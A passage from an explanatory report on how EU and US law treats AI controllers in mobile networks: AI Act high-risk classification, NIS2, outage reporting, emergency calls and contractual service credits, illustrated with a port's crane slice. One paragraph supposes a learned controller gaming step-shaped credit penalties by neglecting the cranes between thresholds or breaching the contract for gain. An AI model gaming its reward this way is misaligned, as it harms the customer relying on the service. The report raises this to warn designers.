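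Whether a controller is high-risk depends on how the term "safety component" is interpreted. The European Commission published its interpretation for consultation in May 2026, in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For critical infrastructure, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. The draft's one example for digital infrastructure is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Its examples of systems outside the category include those that optimise the network, adapt it to customers' needs or predict its load, which closely describes a slicing xApp and a forecasting rApp. Loss of service is not enough by itself, as the Commission also excludes a traffic analysis tool while accepting that it may affect the availability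 of services.

The operator must also be one that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a 2022 resilience directive. The same xApp could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another. The supplier may not know whether an operator is a critical entity, because the operator doesn't have to disclose its status and can demand compliance in the purchase contract instead. A high-risk system stays high-risk even with a person in the loop, because classification depends on its intended purpose.

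These guidelines may still change. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives the same network examples, still referred to the draft in September, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final version won't be binding either. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission notes in the draft's opening chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

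### Is a network controller a safety component?

The case for the narrow reading is that most AI in the RAN, such as link adaptation, can't physically hurt anyone, so applying the full set of duties to every such model would cost operators a great deal and protect few people. Legislators had a similar concern about the old definition of a safety component. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, they explain that it risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. The operators' associations GSMA and ETNO (2023) had already argued, in comments on a regulators' report, that network AI should not generally be classified as high-risk. The EU's network-security rules also cover availability, so a controller left out of the high-risk category is still regulated.

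The strongest evidence against the narrow reading is in the Act itself. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that critical infrastructure is on the list because failures may endanger life and health on a large scale and may disrupt ordinary social and economic life. It also describes safety components as protecting the physical integrity of infrastructure "or the health and safety of persons and property". The draft guidelines merge these alternatives, so that a system has to protect people by protecting the infrastructure. But a controller that starved emergency calls of resource blocks could endanger people without damaging the infrastructure.

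The draft also applies the high-risk category more broadly to roads than to networks. It classifies a traffic control system as high-risk partly because its failure could obstruct ambulances, and it even includes a translation tool for transport staff because clear communication contributes to safety. Blocking a call for an ambulance seems at least as direct a danger. In December 2025, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) called AI "the backbone of next-generation connectivity" in a paper that asked for later deadlines for high-risk systems. That description weakens the operators' position a little, because the more a network depends on AI, the harder it is to treat a failure as a loss of efficiency.

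Recital 55 also helps operators by limiting safety components to systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A fire alarm qualifies, but a scheduler does not, because a cell can't serve anyone without one. The condition therefore tends to exclude the controllers whose failure would do the most damage. A learned controller with a rule-based fallback is dispensable and so might still qualify, but the Commission also wants those classifying a system to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. In either case, an operator could argue that its controller is not a safety component.

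The July amendment complicates the matter because it came after the draft. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency are not safety components. However, the next paragraph of that text makes an exception for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Read literally, this exception is wider than the draft's test for critical infrastructure, which considers only whether a system has a protective function.

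Suppose a crane loses its commands and is left swinging a container over a dock worker. A lawyer for the worker could argue that the slicing controller is a safety component, whatever its purpose, because its failure endangered health and safety. The operator could reply that the list covers only systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and that a crane should stop by itself when it loses its link. The operator's argument is probably good enough for ordinary slicing, but it is weaker for a slice sold specifically for emergency services or remote machinery, because the operator knows what a failure could do.

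### The route through radio equipment law

An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or is itself such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. These regulated products include radio equipment such as base stations. The duties for AI systems that are high-risk on this basis start on 2 August 2028.

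A controller could meet the first condition. The European Commission applies the failure test in its draft chapter on regulated products, though it omits the test for infrastructure. Its example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Timing and latency errors count as malfunctions, but minor service degradation doesn't count as a danger.

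The second condition is much harder to meet. EU radio law lets manufacturers assess the safety of their equipment themselves. They may need an outside assessor for the rules on spectrum use if they don't follow the official standards, but under the July amendment an assessment required solely for spectrum or interference risks does not count. Base stations therefore seem very unlikely to meet the condition, and a controller that breaks an interference limit is not high-risk for that reason alone. Interference that affects health and safety, for instance by disturbing an aircraft's instruments, could still count under the amendment.

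The port's cranes fall under machinery law, which the same amendment changed. The network slice that carries their commands is not part of the machine. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the amendment took machinery and its AI safety components out of the high-risk rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law. Until it does, those safeguards won't cover an AI system that stops a crane when someone walks underneath.

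### Network security and outage reports

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies to public mobile networks whether or not they use AI. Operators must take proportionate measures against anything that could compromise the availability of their services, including faulty models as well as attackers. These include business continuity, secure development and maintenance, and attention to the weaknesses of each direct supplier. An operator could hardly meet these requirements if it deployed an outside vendor's xApp without testing it or having a way to switch it off. Management must approve and oversee the measures and can be liable for failures. The maximum fine for a large operator must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

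After a significant incident, the operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it severely disrupts the service or causes considerable damage to other people or companies. The failure of a crane slice could therefore qualify because of the port's losses, even though it affected only 20 devices.

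The US thresholds depend much more on the number of users. Under the FCC rules in force in 2025, a mobile operator had to report an outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected 900,000 user-minutes, for example 30,000 users for half an hour. Twenty cranes without service for a whole day come to 28,800 user-minutes, about 3 per cent of the threshold. The FCC's count also starts from the number of cell sites out of service, so an outage may go uncounted if a controller starves one slice while every site stays in service. When an outage qualifies, the operator must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering it, file an initial report within three days and file a final one within 30 days. The FCC treats these reports as confidential, so the port can't use them to find out what went wrong.

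### Emergency calls and licences

The rules on emergency calls are the closest the law comes to a hard constraint. US carriers must pass on every wireless 911 call, including calls from phones without a subscription. In the EU, providers of voice services must take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services. Neither rule contains an allowance like the port's 86 bad seconds a day. An operator can't guarantee a radio signal, but it can reserve capacity for emergency calls and let them displace other traffic, using settings that neither the learned controller nor any xApp can change.

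Licences set limits on power and interference. In the US 3.7 GHz band, for example, a base station outside rural areas may radiate at most 1,640 watts per megahertz. The signal at the edge of the licensed area may not exceed −76 dBm per square metre per megahertz, unless the neighbouring licensee agrees to another level. The power limit is an explicit constraint, but the border limit is implicit, and this band has no outside system to do the calculation, unlike the 3.5 GHz band with its spectrum access system. The operator therefore has to work out a safe power and antenna direction for each station near the border and set those values as fixed limits in the controller. The licence holder is responsible for a violation even if a supplier's xApp caused it.

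European law also limits how much capacity a slice may take from other users. Under the 2015 open internet regulation, an operator can sell a specialised service, such as a crane slice that needs guaranteed quality, only if the network has enough capacity for it on top of ordinary internet access and the service does not harm the general quality of that access. A controller that protected the cranes by reducing the ferry passengers' capacity every afternoon could meet the port's contract and still break this rule. The regulation does not set a figure for acceptable harm, so the operator would have to choose a minimum for broadband users and add it as another constraint.

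### Service credits

The port's right to 10-millisecond latency comes only from its contract, not from any of these rules. The usual remedy for a breach is a service credit, a deduction from the customer's next bill. Suppose the port pays €20,000 a month for its slice and loses €15,000 for every hour its cranes stand still. The operator credits 10 per cent of the fee if availability falls below 99.9 per cent in a 30-day month, and 25 per cent if it falls below 99 per cent.

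| Outage in the month | Availability | Credit | Port's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 99.91% | none | €10,000 |
| 1 hour | 99.86% | €2,000 | €15,000 |
| 7 hours | 99.03% | €2,000 | €105,000 |
| 24 hours | 96.67% | €5,000 | €360,000 |

Because the credit is based on the port's fee for the slice rather than on the operations that rely on it, it covers only 1.4 per cent of the port's loss after a day without service. Even if the slice failed for the whole month, the operator would keep €15,000 of the fee.

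Because the credits rise in steps, once the month's outages pass 43 minutes, further downtime costs the operator nothing until they reach 7 hours and 12 minutes. If engineers used the credits as the penalty in training, the controller could learn to stop protecting the cranes between those two points. It could also learn to break the agreement every month if the operator earned more than €5,000 by giving the freed blocks to broadband users. The training penalty or limit should therefore reflect the harm to the customer, or at least rise with every bad minute.

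Exclusions reduce the credit further. Contracts commonly exclude planned maintenance, events beyond the operator's control and faults in the customer's equipment. The port should check whether a new version of the controller counts as planned maintenance, and whether a storm or a ship in front of the antenna counts as an event beyond the operator's control. If both do, the contract excludes many of the situations in which a learned controller is most likely to fail.

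The measurement clause can matter just as much. If the contract divides the month into five-minute intervals and counts one as unavailable only if no packet gets through, the cranes could lose their link for four minutes out of every five without a single interval counting as unavailable. Where the service is measured also matters, because a counter in the core network cannot detect that the base station failed to deliver a command. The operator usually holds the data, and the customer often has to claim the credit within a fixed time. The port can protect itself by numbering its commands and having each crane log the missing ones.

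Many contracts also make the credit the customer's only remedy, or rule out claims for lost profits. The port would do better to negotiate a right to claim proven losses up to a separate cap, and a right to end the contract after repeated failures, than to demand very large credits, which courts may not enforce. English courts, for example, refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in performance. The port could also ask for notice of new controller versions and access to the logs. An operator will charge more for such terms, partly because its own claim against the xApp's supplier may be limited to the price of the licence.

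Someone outside the contract, such as an injured dock worker, gets no service credit. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective software or hardware, but not for a company's lost business. According to its recitals, a product that relies on an internet connection may be defective if it fails to stay safe when the connection drops. The manufacturer of a crane that kept moving after losing its link could therefore be liable, whatever the network operator had promised about the slice.
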